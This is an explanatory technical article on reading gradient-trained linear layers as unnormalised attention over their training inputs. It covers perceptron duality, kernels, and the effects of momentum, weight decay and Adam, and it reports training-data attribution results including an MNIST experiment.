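# Reading gradient-trained linear layers as attention over their training examples

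## Linear layers, error signals and the kernel perceptron

Reading a gradient-trained linear layer as attention over its training examples is a way to trace which of those examples a neural network's output draws on. A network learns by adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, as it processes examples. After training, the examples are no longer used, and what the network learned from them remains in compressed form in the weights, which people can rarely interpret. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, illustrate the question with image generators. If a system can draw a radish walking a dog, and its training set held no such picture, it may have combined pictures of radishes with pictures of people walking dogs, and one would like to know which pictures it used.

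Algebra partly answers the question for linear layers, which make up much of any network. A linear layer's output is exactly the sum of a part due to its starting weights and one term for each training input. The algebra goes back to the 1960s and depends only on what a linear layer computes and how training changes it.

### A linear layer and one step of training

A linear layer multiplies a vector x of d_in numbers by a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. The output, y = Wx, has d_out numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of x. Networks stack such layers with simple nonlinear functions in between, so only the first layer receives the raw image, and each later layer receives the vector computed by the layers below it. Many layers also add a constant vector, the bias, which can be absorbed into W by appending a 1 to every input.

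Training needs a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the target. Gradient descent, in the form that Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives it, repeats one update:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

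For a linear layer the gradient has a special shape. Suppose training event t sends the vector x_t into the layer. Write δ_t for the raw gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs; its i-th entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the i-th output rose. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in networks, obtains δ_t by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer. Now take a single weight, the one in row i and column j. It affects the loss only through output i, and it affects that output in proportion to the j-th entry of x_t. So the derivative for this weight is the i-th entry of δ_t times the j-th entry of x_t. The matrix of all such products is the outer product of the two vectors, written δ_t ⊗ x_t, and a gradient step on this one input becomes

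W ← W − η δ_t ⊗ x_t = W + e_t ⊗ x_t, with e_t = −η δ_t.

The vector e_t is the error signal. The name fits best when the loss is half the squared distance between the output and the target. Then δ_t is the output minus the target, and e_t is the vector from the output to the target, multiplied by the learning rate.

What does the step do to later inputs? Multiplying an outer product by a vector q gives

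(e_t ⊗ x_t) q = (x_t · q) e_t,

where x_t · q is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive when the two vectors point in broadly similar directions, zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles), and negative when they point in opposed ones. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and suppose that on x = (2, 1) its output is 3 too low. With η = 0.1 the error signal is 0.3 and the two weights change by 0.6 and 0.3. On the same input the output now rises by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, since x · x = 5. On the input (1, −2) nothing changes at all, because its dot product with (2, 1) is zero. A training step thus shifts the layer's response to a new input by a multiple of the error signal, and the multiple is the similarity between the new input and the old one.

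### Attention with and without the softmax

Attention retrieves information from a memory of pairs, each consisting of a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t. It compares a query vector q with every key and returns a weighted sum of the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query better. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each attention layer computes a key, a value and a query for every token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying the token's vector by a separate learned matrix for each.

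The usual rule for the mixture is softmax attention, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, write, leaving out a scaling constant, with the weights

exp(k_t · q) / Σ_s exp(k_s · q).

These weights are all positive and sum to one, so the output is an average of the stored values. Unnormalised dot attention, the kind that Irie and colleagues use, drops both the exponential and the denominator:

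Attention(K, V, q) = Σ_t (k_t · q) v_t.

The attention weight is now just the dot product of key and query. It can be negative, so a value can enter the sum with its sign reversed. If a query is orthogonal to every key, the output is zero, whereas softmax attention would return the average of all the values. Doubling the query doubles the output, while under softmax it would shift more of the weight to the best-matching key.

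The softmax denominator is the difference that matters most for tracing an output to its sources. It makes every weight depend on every key, so adding an entry to the memory changes all the other weights. Without the denominator, each term depends only on the query and its own key-value pair, and a new entry adds a term without changing the rest. If the key is a training input x_t and the value is its error signal e_t, that term is exactly the shift computed above for a single training step.

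### Rosenblatt's rule and the signed sum

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron as a model of how a brain might store what it perceives. Rosenblatt (1958) opened *The Perceptron* with questions that included in what form a biological system stores information and how the stored information influences recognition. For the perceptron, at least, the learning rule makes the answers easy to write down.

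Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, state the rule as follows. Every training input x_i carries a label y_i, either +1 or −1. The perceptron keeps a single weight vector w, which starts at zero, and predicts the sign of w · x_i. If the prediction is right, w stays as it is. If it is wrong,

w ← w + y_i x_i,

so the rule adds a misclassified positive example to the weights and subtracts a misclassified negative one. Since nothing else ever changes w, the finished weight vector must be

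w = Σ_i α_i x_i,

where α_i is the label y_i times the number of mistakes the rule made on example i. The weights are a signed sum of training inputs. One can also obtain the rule as gradient descent on a loss that is zero for a correct prediction and equal to −y_i (w · x_i) for a wrong one. With a learning rate of 1, the error signal is then y_i after a mistake and zero otherwise.

Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof that the perceptron makes only finitely many corrections if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary through the origin puts all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other. In the version that Freund and Schapire present, no input is longer than R, and some vector u of length 1 satisfies y_i (u · x_i) ≥ γ for every example, where γ > 0. Each mistake raises w · u by at least γ, so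 after k mistakes the length of w is at least kγ. Each mistake also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the cross term 2y_i (w · x_i) cannot be positive when the prediction was wrong. The length is therefore at most R√k. Both bounds can hold only if k ≤ (R/γ)². The number of entries in the input vectors does not appear in this limit.

### The same prediction in dual form

In 1964 three researchers in Moscow published a method of pattern recognition based on what they called potential functions. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that the perceptron's operation is one realisation of the method, so that their convergence theorems covered the perceptron too. Freund and Schapire credit them with the observation that the perceptron never needs its inputs except in dot products with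 one another. Substituting the signed sum for w shows why. For a new input q,

primal form: prediction = sign(w · q)

dual form: prediction = sign(Σ_i α_i (x_i · q)).

The primal and dual forms always give the same output. The primal form requires storing only w, so the training examples can be discarded, while the dual form requires storing the examples with their coefficients and comparing each example with q. The dual form is unnormalised dot attention, with the training inputs as keys, the coefficients as scalar values and the new input as the query.

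Training can run in the dual form as well. Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson, in *From Margin To Sparsity*, set the two updates side by side: adding η y_i to the coefficient of example i has the same effect as adding η y_i x_i to the weight vector, so a program can keep the list of coefficients and never form w. (Later results known as representer theorems establish a similar expansion for the minimisers of a broad class of regularised losses.)

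An example on which the perceptron never erred has a coefficient of zero and drops out of the sum. In an experiment by Freund and Schapire, most of the training examples dropped out this way. They trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using the dual form with a similarity measure more elaborate than the dot product. After thirty passes through the data, the classifier that told zeros from other digits had made an average of 844 mistakes on 740 distinct images, across runs with the data in different orders. It classified new images by comparing them only with the images it had misclassified during training.

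The list of examples stored in the dual form depends on the order of training as well as on the data, so another run could produce a different list. Graepel and colleagues point out that reordering one training set may well yield a great many different sparse classifiers, all consistent with it. If two images are near-duplicates, for example, the perceptron may store whichever comes first and leave the other out of the sum.

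### What another kernel gains

A kernel is a function K(x, z) of two inputs that equals a dot product after some fixed transformation φ of both:

K(x, z) = φ(x) · φ(z).

The ordinary dot product is the case in which φ leaves its input unchanged. One need not write φ down to know that it exists. By Mercer's theorem, which Graepel and colleagues cite, it is enough that K is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means roughly that no weighted combination of inputs comes out with a negative squared length. Because the dual perceptron touches its inputs only through dot products, one can put K in place of each of them, in training and in prediction alike:

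prediction = sign(Σ_i α_i K(x_i, q)).

The result is the kernel perceptron. Domingos gives the general form of a kernel machine as y = g(Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b), where g is an optional nonlinear function and b is a constant. In the kernel perceptron, g is the sign function and b is zero.

A problem with four points shows the benefit of a kernel. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative. No straight line separates the two classes, so the ordinary perceptron would keep making mistakes forever. The kernel perceptron can use K(x, z) = (1 + x · z)², which equals 9 between any of the points and itself and 1 between any two different ones. A score of zero counts as a mistake. The first point, (1, 1), scores zero, so it enters the sum with a plus sign. The second then scores 1, which is right. The third also scores 1, which is wrong, so it enters with a minus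 sign. The fourth scores 1 − 1 = 0 and also enters with a minus sign. On the second pass, the first point scores 9 − 1 − 1 = 7, which is right, but the second scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and enters with a plus sign. Both positive points now score 8 and both negative points −8, so training ends after four corrections. The sum of the four kernels simplifies to 8q₁q₂, eight times the product of the new input's two coordinates. The perceptron learned this product, which separates the classes, by comparing examples, without anyone supplying it as a feature.

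A kernel can correspond to a very large number of features. For inputs with three entries, the squared kernel corresponds to ten: a constant, the three entries, their squares and their pairwise products, some with a factor of √2. For the digit images, with 784 pixels each, the fourth-power kernel (1 + x · z)⁴ corresponds to about 16 billion features, yet each comparison still requires only one dot product of 784 numbers and a little arithmetic. The bound on mistakes still holds, with R and γ measured in the feature space, because it doesn't depend on the dimension. In Freund and Schapire's experiments, predicting with the final weight vectors after ten passes misclassified 13.5% of the test images with the plain dot product, 2.3% with the squared kernel and 1.6% with the fourth-power kernel.

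As Graepel and colleagues note, the dual form is advantageous when the features far outnumber the training examples. A linear layer in a network is usually in the opposite situation, because its weight matrix has a fixed size while the record of training inputs grows with every step. Someone explaining an existing layer also can't choose the kernel freely. Gradient descent on a linear layer yields the dot product, and putting another kernel into the finished sum would describe a different model. Irie and colleagues suggest that a stronger kernel might give better models, but it would require using the dual form during training too, which would be computationally prohibitive. They keep the dot product and extend the identity from the perceptron's single output to the weight matrices of deep networks.

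The identity also works in the opposite direction, to make attention more efficient. Schlag and colleagues show that without the softmax, a transformer can add the outer product of each token's value and key to a small matrix and multiply that matrix by the query, instead of keeping a growing list of keys and values. The matrix acts as the weights of a linear layer, updated with each token, which makes linear attention formally equivalent, apart from normalisation, to the "fast weight" networks of the early 1990s.

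## Writing a trained layer as attention over its training inputs

Linear attention combines a growing list of keys and values into one matrix. Conversely, the weight matrix of a trained layer can be expanded into a list of keys and values, with one pair for each input the layer received during training.

Irie and colleagues start from a statement about matrices in general, their Proposition 1. Suppose that W is a sum of T outer products, v₁ ⊗ k₁ up to v_T ⊗ k_T. Multiplying each term by q, as for a single training step, gives

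W q = Σ_t (k_t · q) v_t.

The right-hand side is unnormalised dot attention over the T pairs, so a layer can store either the matrix or the pairs.

### From the update rule to the dual form

Gradient descent builds exactly such a matrix. Each training event t adds e_t ⊗ x_t to the weights, so a layer that starts from W₀ has, after T events, the matrix

W = W₀ + Σ_t e_t ⊗ x_t.

Multiplying both sides by a test query q gives the result that Irie and colleagues state as Corollary 1:

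primal form: y = W q

dual form: y = W₀ q + Σ_t (x_t · q) e_t.

The derivation makes few assumptions about the training run. Each error signal depends on the loss, the layers above and the weights at that point in training, but once backpropagation has computed it, the sum treats it as a fixed vector. The identity therefore holds for any loss with a gradient, at any depth in the network, and for large learning rates as well as small ones, whether or not training has converged. W₀ need not be random. If someone resumes training from an existing model, W₀ is that model's matrix and the sum covers only the later inputs. The identity does not explain the query, however. In any layer but the first, the trained layers below compute q, and the dual form of this layer does not show how.

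Irie and colleagues write that "none of the mathematical results we'll discuss is novel", and in their conference slides they describe the corollary as the matrix version of the duality that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr found for the perceptron. Their contribution was to compute it for trained networks.

The same matrix also appears in theories of human memory. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, trace it to Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, which starts at zero and adds the outer product of a key and a value for each new item. The value is the content to remember in Kohonen's model but an error in a trained layer, so the layer accumulates corrections.

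### Three training examples by hand

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to follow through both forms. Let W₀ be zero, let the loss be half the squared distance between output and target, and let η = 0.5. Each error signal is then half the vector from the current output to the target. The layer trains on three examples, once each, in this order:

| Event | Training key x_t | Target | Output before the step | Error signal e_t |
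|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (0.125, 0.25) |

The three outer products sum to a matrix with rows (0.25, −0.125) and (0.5, 0.75). For the test query q = (2, 1), the primal form multiplies this matrix by q, which gives (0.375, 1.75).

The dual form never uses the matrix. It compares q with the three keys, which gives attention weights of 2, 3 and 1, and adds up the weighted error signals:

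2 × (0.5, 0) + 3 × (−0.25, 0.5) + 1 × (0.125, 0.25) = (1, 0) + (−0.75, 1.5) + (0.125, 0.25) = (0.375, 1.75).

The sum shows how much each example contributes to the output, which the matrix alone does not. Nearly all of the second output, 1.5 out of 1.75, comes from the second example. The first output is small because two large terms, 1 and −0.75, almost cancel. The stored values also differ considerably from the targets. The third example had the target (0, 1), but its error signal is (0.125, 0.25). This is because the second step had already moved the second output halfway to its target and had pushed the first output below zero, which the third step then partly corrected.

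### Order, orthogonal queries and other decompositions

In a remark on the corollary, Irie and colleagues note that shuffling the stored pairs doesn't affect any output, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Changing the order of training can change the output, because each error signal depends on what the network had learned by then. If the layer above trains on the same examples in reverse, the error signals are (0, 0.5) for x₃, (0, 0.25) for x₂ and (0.5, −0.125) for x₁, and the output for q becomes (1, 1) instead of (0.375, 1.75). In deeper layers the keys also depend on when they were stored, since the same image produces a different vector at each pass as the layers below change. Only the first layer's keys, which are the raw inputs, stay the same throughout training.

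If a query is orthogonal to every training key, all the attention weights are zero and the output is W₀q, the same as before training. In the small example, only the zero query is orthogonal to every key, because the three keys span the plane. If the layer has a bias, represented by appending a 1 to every input, each attention weight becomes x_t · q + 1. For a query orthogonal to all the original inputs, training then changes the output by the unweighted sum of the error signals, which is the change in the bias.

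The decomposition is also not unique. The trained matrix in the example equals

(0.25, 0.5) ⊗ (1, 0) + (−0.125, 0.75) ⊗ (0, 1),

which is a memory with two slots instead of three. Its keys even coincide with x₁ and x₃, yet its values are simply the columns of the matrix and match no error that occurred in training. For q = (2, 1) it returns (0.375, 1.75) like the others. Any weight matrix has countless decompositions of this kind, some of them much more compact than the training record. Irie and colleagues prefer the one in Corollary 1 because it ties a test input to training inputs, but nothing in the finished weights singles it out. To obtain it, someone has to record the training run or repeat it.

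The corollary applies to every gradient-trained linear layer, including the projections that produce the keys, values and queries in a transformer's attention layers. Each projection is therefore attention over its training inputs. Irie and colleagues describe two levels of retrieval, in which the projections first retrieve from the training data without a softmax, and the softmax attention then retrieves from the projections' outputs for the current text.

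### In what sense the layer forgets nothing

Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is "forgotten". Every pair from the first training event to the last is still in the sum with its original value, and they write that the only limit on what the layer can recall is, roughly, retrieval.

The three-example layer shows how performance on an early example can worsen even though every training term remains in the sum. After the first event, the output for x₁ was (0.5, 0), halfway to its target of (1, 0). At the end of training it is (0.25, 0.5), which is 0.9 from the target, compared with 1 before any training. The term from x₁ is intact, but x₂ has a dot product of 1 with x₁, so the second pair adds (−0.25, 0.5) to every output for x₁. Deleting that pair from the sum would return the output to (0.5, 0). Irie and colleagues give the same explanation for why a network trained on two image datasets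 in sequence performs badly on the first. Gershman and colleagues see a parallel in psychology. They argue that there is no decisive evidence that the brain ever permanently loses stored memories, and that memory failures come mostly from failures to retrieve them.

The remark applies only to the dual form, where the training pairs are written out in full. The matrix has a fixed number of entries, and many different training histories lead to the same one, so no procedure could recover the pairs from the weights. The slides qualify the claim that nothing is forgotten with "but it is still equivalent to a fixed storage linear layer". Irie and colleagues also point out that a memory that grows with every event computes the same function here as a matrix of fixed size, even though it sounds more powerful. Storing everything therefore brings no benefit unless the retrieval mechanism can exploit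 it.

### Batches and token sequences

So far each step has used one input. In practice each step uses a minibatch of B examples, and the training code usually averages their losses. The step then adds B outer products, each with the error signal −(η/B) δ, where δ is the raw gradient of that example's own loss. The number of pairs T is therefore the batch size times the number of steps. All the errors in a batch are computed with the same weights. If x₁ and x₂ in the small example had shared a batch, neither error would have reflected the other example, and the two signals would have been (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25). When the learning rate follows a schedule, each error signal uses the rate for its step. Gradient clipping, which shortens a step that exceeds a set length, multiplies all the error signals of that step by the same factor.

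Language models add a further sum over tokens, because a linear layer in a transformer processes each token of a sequence separately with the same weights. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for training-data attribution, write the gradient of one sequence's loss as the sum over its token positions of the outer product of the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output. Each token thus supplies its own key and error signal, and a document's share of an output is the sum of its tokens' terms. At test time, each position in the prompt supplies its own query. Except in the topmost layers, later positions draw on a token through attention, so the token's error signal includes a share of their losses as well as the loss on its own prediction.

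A convolutional layer also fits the pattern. It applies one matrix to many patches of an image, so every patch becomes a key. An embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token, acts as a linear layer whose input is 1 at the token's index and 0 elsewhere. Its attention weights are 1 for every earlier occurrence of the same token and 0 for all other tokens. Normalisation layers, which rescale each feature separately, do not fit because their weight gradient is an elementwise product of the two vectors instead of an outer product, as Liu and colleagues note.

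The record holds d_in + d_out numbers for every event, while the layer's matrix holds d_in × d_out. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the record is larger than the matrix after 2,048 tokens, fewer than a long document contains.

### Momentum and weight decay

Few large models train by plain gradient descent. Two common additions, momentum and weight decay, leave the keys alone and only rescale the values.

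Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along that total. In the version that *Why Momentum Really Works* presents, each step first sets z ← βz + ∇L and then w ← w − ηz, with β between 0 and 1. The gradient from step t enters z in full at step t. At the next step a fraction β of it is still there and moves the weights again, then a fraction β², and so on until the last step, T. In total, the gradient has moved the weights by

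1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−t) = (1 − β^(T−t+1)) / (1 − β)

times what a single plain step would have done. The dual form survives with each error signal multiplied by this factor. With minibatches, t and T count steps here, and all the pairs from one step share a factor. For β = 0.9 the factor is 1 for the last step, 1.9 for the one before it and 6.5 for the tenth from the end, and it approaches 10. It is within one per cent of that limit after 44 steps. In a run of many thousands of steps, momentum therefore multiplies nearly all the values by the same constant and leaves their proportions alone; only the final few dozen steps count for less. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) uses the other common convention, in which each new gradient enters with a weight of 1 − β, and the factor then approaches 1 instead.

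With momentum, a training example therefore enters the running total of gradients first and then, through it, the weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses this to develop an interpretation close to the dual form. It treats a linear layer trained by plain gradient descent as an associative memory with one level, and momentum as adding a second level that stores the gradients.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. In its decoupled form, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives for the optimizer AdamW, the step subtracts ηλ times the current weights directly, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Combined with plain gradient descent this is

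W ← (1 − ηλ) W + e_t ⊗ x_t.

The pair from step t goes through T − t later steps, and each multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, so

W = (1 − ηλ)^T W₀ + Σ_t (1 − ηλ)^(T−t) e_t ⊗ x_t.

This qualifies the remark about forgetting. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step keeps 99.995% of the existing weights, so after 20,000 steps the oldest terms retain only about 37% of their size, and those from the middle of the run about 61%. The initial weights W₀ shrink too, so a query q orthogonal to every training key now receives only a scaled-down copy of W₀q.

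*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the trained weights as a moving average of past updates, in which an update from n steps ago is multiplied by about e^(−n/τ). The timescale τ is 1/(ηλ), or 20,000 steps in the example. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), λ is typically 0.1 in the training of large language models. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, τ would be about 33,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps the earliest pairs would retain 5% of their original contribution. They would be mostly forgotten, although in exact arithmetic their contribution never reaches zero.

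Learning rates are rarely constant, though, and the factor for a pair is the product of 1 − η_sλ over all later steps s. If the rate in the first example fell linearly from 0.1 to zero, the oldest terms would keep about 61% instead of 37%. *Straight to Zero* therefore stresses that the value of ηλ at an update's own step does not determine its share in the final weights. *Power Lines* (2025) computes these shares for a schedule that rises during the first tenth of training and then falls to zero. With both momentum and decoupled decay, the factor is (aⁿ − βⁿ)/(a − β), where a = 1 − ηλ and n = T − t + 1. It is still a single number for each step, and anyone with the run's logged settings can compute it afterwards.

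### Why Adam breaks the simple form

Adam, and its variant AdamW with decoupled weight decay, are the usual optimizers for large models, and with them no single number per pair is enough. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, write Adam's step for a gradient g_t as

m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

w_t = w_(t−1) − η m_t / (√v_t + ε),

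where the squares, roots and divisions apply to each weight separately and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first line is momentum again. The trouble comes from v_t, a running average of squared gradients, which gives every weight its own step size.

To see the effect, switch momentum off (β₁ = 0) and write s_ij for the divisor √v_t + ε that belongs to the weight in row i and column j. A step on the key x with the error signal e now changes that weight by e_i x_j / s_ij. For a query q, output i therefore shifts by

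e_i Σ_j x_j q_j / s_ij.

Under plain gradient descent the shift was e_i Σ_j x_j q_j, with the same dot product for every i. Adam replaces it with a weighted dot product whose weights 1/s_ij differ between output units. Suppose that x = (1, 1) and q = (1, −1), and that the divisors are 1 and 0.1 for the first output and 0.1 and 1 for the second. The attention weight is then 1 − 10 = −9 for the first output and 10 − 1 = 9 for the second. The ordinary dot product is zero, so under plain gradient descent this training example would have no influence on the query's output. A single attention weight would suffice for all outputs only if each s_ij were the product of a factor for i and a factor for j.

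Adam's first step shows the same thing without invented divisors. Practical versions of Adam correct m and v for having started at zero, so after one step m equals g, v equals g², and each weight moves up or down by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose a layer with one output and zero initial weights takes its first step on x = (3, 1), and its output is too low. Plain gradient descent adds a multiple of (3, 1) to the weights, while Adam adds η × (1, 1). The query (1, −3) is orthogonal to the training input, so its output stays at zero under plain gradient descent. Under Adam it becomes −2η, so the remark about orthogonal queries no longer holds.

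One can still write the trained layer as an exact sum over its training events by storing the divisors from every step and treating them as given. With momentum, the factor for each weight becomes a blend of the factors 1/s_ij from step t onwards. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) likewise states that its exact sum for whole networks extends to optimizers with any variation of adaptive step sizes, as long as one can write the update in terms of gradients aggregated over the training data. Storing the divisors may also take relatively little space. The 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 16.8 million divisors per step, whereas the keys and errors of a batch of 500,000 tokens come to 4.1 billion numbers. But each training event now has 4,096 attention weights instead of one, so a reader must choose an output before ranking the training inputs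 by their similarity to the query.

More seriously, the divisors depend on all the examples. An input with large gradients raises v for the weights it affects, which reduces the steps that later examples take there. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, this influence lasts for about a thousand steps. Within a batch, the gradients are summed before they are squared, so v also includes products of different examples' gradients, which can't be assigned to any one example. The match between a key and a query therefore depends on the rest of the data under Adam, whereas under plain gradient descent it depends only on those two vectors. One example can still affect another under plain gradient descent, through the weights that determine the other's error signal.

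### Attribution methods that correct for Adam

Several groups have tried to fix training-data attribution for Adam. Most of their methods score an example by its effect on a loss instead of splitting up a layer's output, but they face the same obstacle. The simplest fix is to treat Adam's scaling of the gradients as fixed. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) multiplies the summed gradients at step k by a matrix P_k, which stays the same when the weight of one training example changes. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* rewrites Adam's update as momentum with a scaling vector taken from the optimizer. Both methods keep the attribution linear, but they leave out how one example changes the scaling for the others.

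LESS, a 2024 method for selecting instruction-tuning data, compares the step Adam would take on a training example with the gradient of a target example. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites LESS's finding that selection with this correction consistently beats selection based on plain gradients when Adam trains the model. Liu and colleagues take Adam's running averages from before the step and update them with the one example's gradient alone, which gives the direction Adam would have moved if that example had been the whole batch. These directions do not add up to the step Adam actually took, because each includes the momentum from earlier batches and has its own divisor. They can be used to rank examples, but they lack the additivity that makes the dual form exact.

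Ding and colleagues measured how much each example's contribution depends on the optimizer. They used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that credits each example with its average marginal effect over many subsets of the data. They estimated it by repeated retraining on the same data and architecture, once with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and once with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because such estimates are noisy and noise lowers a correlation. At different points in the paper, they also quote correlations of 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 between scores that assume SGD and true contributions under Adam, so the mismatch evidently varies a great deal with the setting. The 0.84 comes from a comparison within a single run, where their own formula, which replaces the raw gradient with Adam's update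 direction, reaches 0.999. However, the reference in that comparison is the effect of a single explicit Adam step, which is much easier to predict than the outcome of a whole training run.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They removed an example from one training step, replayed all the later steps, and measured how the final loss on a validation example changed. Their method, AdamW-influence, estimates this change by perturbing the example's gradient and following the disturbance through the weights and both running averages, so it includes the changes in scaling that the simpler repairs leave out. They compared the true ranking of the examples with the rankings given by AdamW-influence and by a method that assumes SGD. For GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.00001, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 with the SGD method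 to 0.84 with AdamW-influence. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest of three learning rates and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. AdamW-influence did better in every setting they tried, but a correlation of 0.28 is still poor. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation that both methods share, which becomes less accurate as the learning rate and the number of remaining steps grow.

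These corrections also affect what one has to save during training. Under plain gradient descent, the inner product of two examples' gradients for a layer is the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their raw gradients, so a program can compute it without forming the large gradient matrices. Adam's division by s_ij breaks this factorisation. Ding and colleagues restore it approximately by replacing the divisor with a linear expansion around its value at the previous step. On a small GPT-2, their method processed 88 sequences per second, compared with 92 for training without attribution and 26 for computing every example's Adam step directly. Liu and colleagues point to two further constraints. The scaling needs the optimizer's state at the step where the example occurred, so one must apply it during training. It also acts on each weight separately, so it has to come before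 any random projection that mixes the weights to save space. Their library handles the second constraint by keeping the gradients of a random subset of individual weights and scaling only those. Irie and colleagues avoided these problems in their image experiments by training with plain stochastic gradient descent.

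## Recording training and reading the attention weights

To compute the dual form of their image classifiers, Irie and colleagues left the training procedure unchanged and added some bookkeeping around it:

1. Choose the linear layers to examine.
2. Train the network as usual. Whenever a training input passes through a chosen layer, save the vector that enters the layer, with a note of which example it belongs to and at which step.
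3. After training, run the test input through the finished network and keep the vector that enters each chosen layer. This is the layer's test query.
4. Take the dot product of the query with every saved key of the same layer.
5. Rank the training events by these attention weights, or add up the weights by class.

The record should include only inputs for which the training code computes a loss, which excludes validation passes. Each saved vector must be the one the layer multiplied by its weights. For example, if the code randomly crops or flips images, the first layer's key is the altered image.

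Running the training set through the finished network cannot replace the record made during training. It would give more uniform keys in the deeper layers, but the weight matrix is not a sum over those keys. The analysis therefore does not apply to models that are already trained. Irie and colleagues list this among its limits.

### Layers, keys and totals

The last layer of a classifier is the easiest to interpret because its output is the class scores that determine the prediction. In an earlier layer, the dual form splits up a hidden vector, whose effect on the prediction depends on the layers above. The first layer needs little recording because its keys are the raw training inputs. The dataset and a count of how often each example appeared are enough to compute its attention weights.

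Computing the attention weights requires only the keys. But with the keys alone, one cannot tell an example the network got badly wrong from one it had already learned. An example it had already learned has an error signal near zero, so its term in the sum is also near zero, however large its attention weight. By saving the error signals too, one can compute every term in full. One can also check the record for errors such as a missing batch, because the initial weights plus all the outer products must equal the trained matrix up to rounding.

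Irie and colleagues based their analysis on attention weights alone and point out that the usual heatmaps of attention in transformers also leave out the value vectors. They tried combining each weight with the length of its error signal, but the plots showed no consistent trend, presumably because the length doesn't depend on the signs of the error's components.

The next choice is whether to rank the training examples by attention weight or add up the weights for each class. The two methods can disagree. Suppose three training images of one class have weights of 9, 1 and 1, and three of another class have 5, 5 and 5. The top match belongs to the first class, but the second class has the larger total, 15 compared with 11. Ranking picks out individual examples that a person can look at, while a total also counts the many moderate matches that a list of top matches leaves out.

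Totals also take far less computation and memory. Because the dot product is linear, the sum of a class's attention weights equals the dot product of the query with the sum of that class's keys. A program that needs only totals can therefore keep one running sum per class and layer and discard the keys. For a digit classifier with ten classes and 2,384 numbers per training event, the sums take about 95 kilobytes. A total measures how well the query matches the class's average key, multiplied by the number of keys in the class, and it omits the details that distinguish one example from another.

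### Handwritten digits

Irie and colleagues examined a classifier with two hidden layers of 800 units, each followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its three linear layers turn 784 pixels into 800 numbers, those into another 800, and those into ten class scores. Irie and colleagues trained the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for 3,000 updates with a batch size of 128. This gives 384,000 keys per layer, a little over six for each of the 60,000 training images. The trained network classified 97% of the test images correctly.

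For every test image, they compared the class that received the largest total attention weight with the class the network predicted. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Linear layer | Network correct: largest total matches its prediction | Network wrong: largest total matches its prediction | Network wrong: largest total matches the true digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
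| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

With ten classes, guessing would give about 10%. When the network makes a mistake, the totals match its answer much more often than they match the correct label, as one would hope of a method meant to explain the network's behaviour. At 97% accuracy, though, each run has only about 300 errors among the 10,000 test images.

The first row is a useful baseline because training doesn't affect the attention weights in that layer. Both the keys and the query are raw images, so an untrained network would give the same totals. The 75.1% therefore reflects how much digits of the same class overlap in their pixels, and the 49.5% means only that misread digits often resemble the class the network chose. Only the rise from the first layer to the third can come from what the network learned. A simple explanation for that rise is that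 training makes the hidden vectors of one class more alike, so any comparison of a test image with class averages should work better in later layers.

Irie and colleagues also added up the weights differently in the first layer. Its dot products can be negative, so they summed absolute values, and a training image strongly opposed to the test image counted as much as a strongly similar one. In the second and third layers, the ReLU keeps every key and query at zero or above, so no attention weight can be negative. Whether a training event raised or lowered an output in those layers depends entirely on its error signal, which the totals leave out.

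The omission lowers accuracy. Used as a classifier, the third layer's totals would give the right digit for about 83% of the test images, compared with 97% for the network itself. The network computes its class scores from the same query and keys, but it also uses the error signals and the initial weights.

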